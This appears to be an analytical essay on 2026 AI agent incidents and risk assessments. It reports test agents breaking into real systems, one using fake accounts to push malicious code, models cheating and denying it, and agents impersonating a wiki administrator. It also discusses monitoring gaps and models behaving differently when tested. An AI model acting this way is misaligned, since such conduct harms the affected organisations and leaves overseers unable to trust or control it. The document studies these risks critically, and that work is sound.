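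More recent evidence on replication is limited. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, relays a warning from Anthropic that its models may soon be able to install themselves on other machines and keep running without human help. This forecast deserves some weight because it comes from the models' developer, but it is not a test result.

### Tests that reached real systems

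In the summer of 2026, several companies and AISI disclosed that agents had done real harm during tests. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

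Anthropic found that the models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

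The models' behaviour was partly excusable, because their instructions contained a false statement and a model that doubted every instruction would be useless. This excuse is weaker in AISI's case, because AISI had deliberately connected the agent, Claude Mythos 5, to the internet. The agent's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

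These agents failed in nearly the opposite way to AutoGPT. They kept track of the goal, worked around obstacles and persisted even when the facts no longer matched their instructions. The agents running a simulated business in Vending-Bench had the same fault when they pursued a supplier without checking whether the delivery was late, but their emails did not reach a real supplier.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. It occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%, and at that rate ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted only break-ins, and in many of its transcripts the model may never have had a real system within reach. AISI's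 challenge may also have been unusually likely to provoke the behaviour. In both sets of tests the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter it.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. He has a point, since the agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them. But an agent that enters a company's systems does the same damage whatever it was trying to do. An agent that does harm while following an ordinary assignment is arguably more worrying, because ordinary assignments are far more common than harmful ones.

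Newer models behaved better when the tests were repeated, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training could have improved, or the models could have recognised that they were being tested. Recognition would make the improvement hard to interpret, since a model that suspects a test may behave well because someone is watching, or behave worse, as in the four break-ins, because it assumes that nothing it does is real.

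### A judgement that rests on what models can't do

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's models shows that incompetence is still a large part of the case for safety. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

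METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company's safety case relies partly on error compounding, since a model would have to get many things right, without anyone noticing, to cause a catastrophe.

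That argument holds as long as the error rate stays high. A harmful plan of 20 steps succeeds about 12% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, but about 67% of the time at 98%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Compounding can also help defenders. If monitoring catches only one harmful action in ten, it still has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But this calculation assumes that each action has an independent chance of detection. If all 20 actions fall into a gap in the monitoring, it catches none of them.

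METR's judgement will also go out of date quickly, because it applies to the models of mid-July. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about two and a half times as long by early December.

### AI research speeds up before it runs unsupervised

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about a different risk, that AI will help develop more capable AI faster than people can prepare for it. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from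 AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The estimate of twice the pace is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

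Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace at which models improve would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. To double the overall pace through better methods alone, researchers would have to more than double the pace at which they find them. They also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes four times the labour.

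Her argument fits into one formula. Let *a* be the extra speed that AI contributes, so that *a* = 1 means a doubling, and let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from better methods. The speed-up in labour is then

$$L = \left(1 + \frac{a}{s}\right)^2$$

Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten by now, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

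The result depends heavily on the overall pace. If *s* is one half and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, an overall pace of 2 gives a labour speed-up of about 7. A pace of 1.4 gives 2.7, and METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives 1.3 to 16. The staff's reports only weakly support the higher values. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers earlier in 2026, they typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that.

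Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this on trust. The extrapolation makes the large assumption that a trend about a year old will continue, though METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration.

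None of this required agents to work unsupervised for months. In June METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions on hard tasks. A researcher can correct such a mistake in a minute and still save days of work. Because people can supply the plan, an agent's weak planning is a poor safeguard against this risk.

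It may already be too late for the risk's early warning signs to give advance notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that second threshold.

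### Can people supervise an agent by reading its work?

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI safety, made a more hopeful argument in 2023, during the AutoGPT period. He argued that agents built from language models might be easier to supervise than other kinds of advanced AI. Their goals, plans and memories are in ordinary language, so a person can read them. The owner can also include safety in the goal, for example by telling the agent to make money selling shoes without harming anyone and to ask before doing anything risky. A second model can review each plan before the agent acts.

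Herd conceded that this left open whether people would choose good goals and whether an agent would keep its goals over time. ChaosGPT and the later experiments on goal drift and compaction showed that both doubts were reasonable.

Readable text has nevertheless been very useful for finding out what went wrong. Anthropic could diagnose motivated reasoning only because the models had written their reasoning down, and it found the incidents by searching transcripts. But there is now far more text than people can read. After learning of the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, one person would need about 20,000 working years to read them. An automatic first scan picked out 9.2 million, which would still take nearly 400 years, so Claude reviewed them. Anthropic's first, narrower search also relied on an AI agent and missed the set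 of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

The agent also has to be honest in the reasoning it writes while it works. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This doesn't refute Herd, because a model's answer to a question is not the same as its reasoning during the task, but it does mean that a supervisor can't rely on asking the agent what it did.

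Herd's argument also fits the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. GPT-4 had learned to write mostly by imitating people, and scaffolds like AutoGPT's supplied its goals and memories as plain sentences. Reinforcement learning has since shaped how models reason, which may make their reasoning harder for people to follow. Reading an agent's work is still a good way to investigate an incident, but a less certain way to prevent one, because a break-in can be over before anyone has read about it.

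### Tidy tasks, money and time

Some sceptics doubt that success on well-defined tests is good evidence of danger, because real-world tasks are rarely well defined. The November assessment has this weakness too, because much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. An agent that can't stock a shop with products people want is unlikely to run a political campaign or take over an industry.

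This is a good argument against the largest fears about current agents, but it applies less well to computer crime. Hacking is one of the tidier tasks because the agent finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. The 2026 incidents also took place on real systems that nobody had prepared for a test. Much AI research is tidy in the same way, since a researcher can measure whether a change to a model raises its score.

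Agents also still need access, money and time. An agent can't use a bank account that nobody has given it, and it must earn more than its computing costs to support itself. Andon Market's agent had a shop, a budget and two employees, and it was losing money in September. Deliveries still take days and a large training run still takes weeks, however quickly the agent thinks.

Access is the least dependable of these limits, because people grant it. Users connect their email and calendars to agents for convenience, a configuration error gave Claude internet access, and AISI allowed internet access deliberately because that was its usual practice at the time. Lack of money is less of a limit for an agent that uses its owner's computers, as a rogue deployment inside an AI company would.

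Time helps only if someone learns of the problem and acts on it. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They were impersonating its administrator by late May 2026. The public learned of the takeover around the start of September, and by then OpenAI had apparently known for months.
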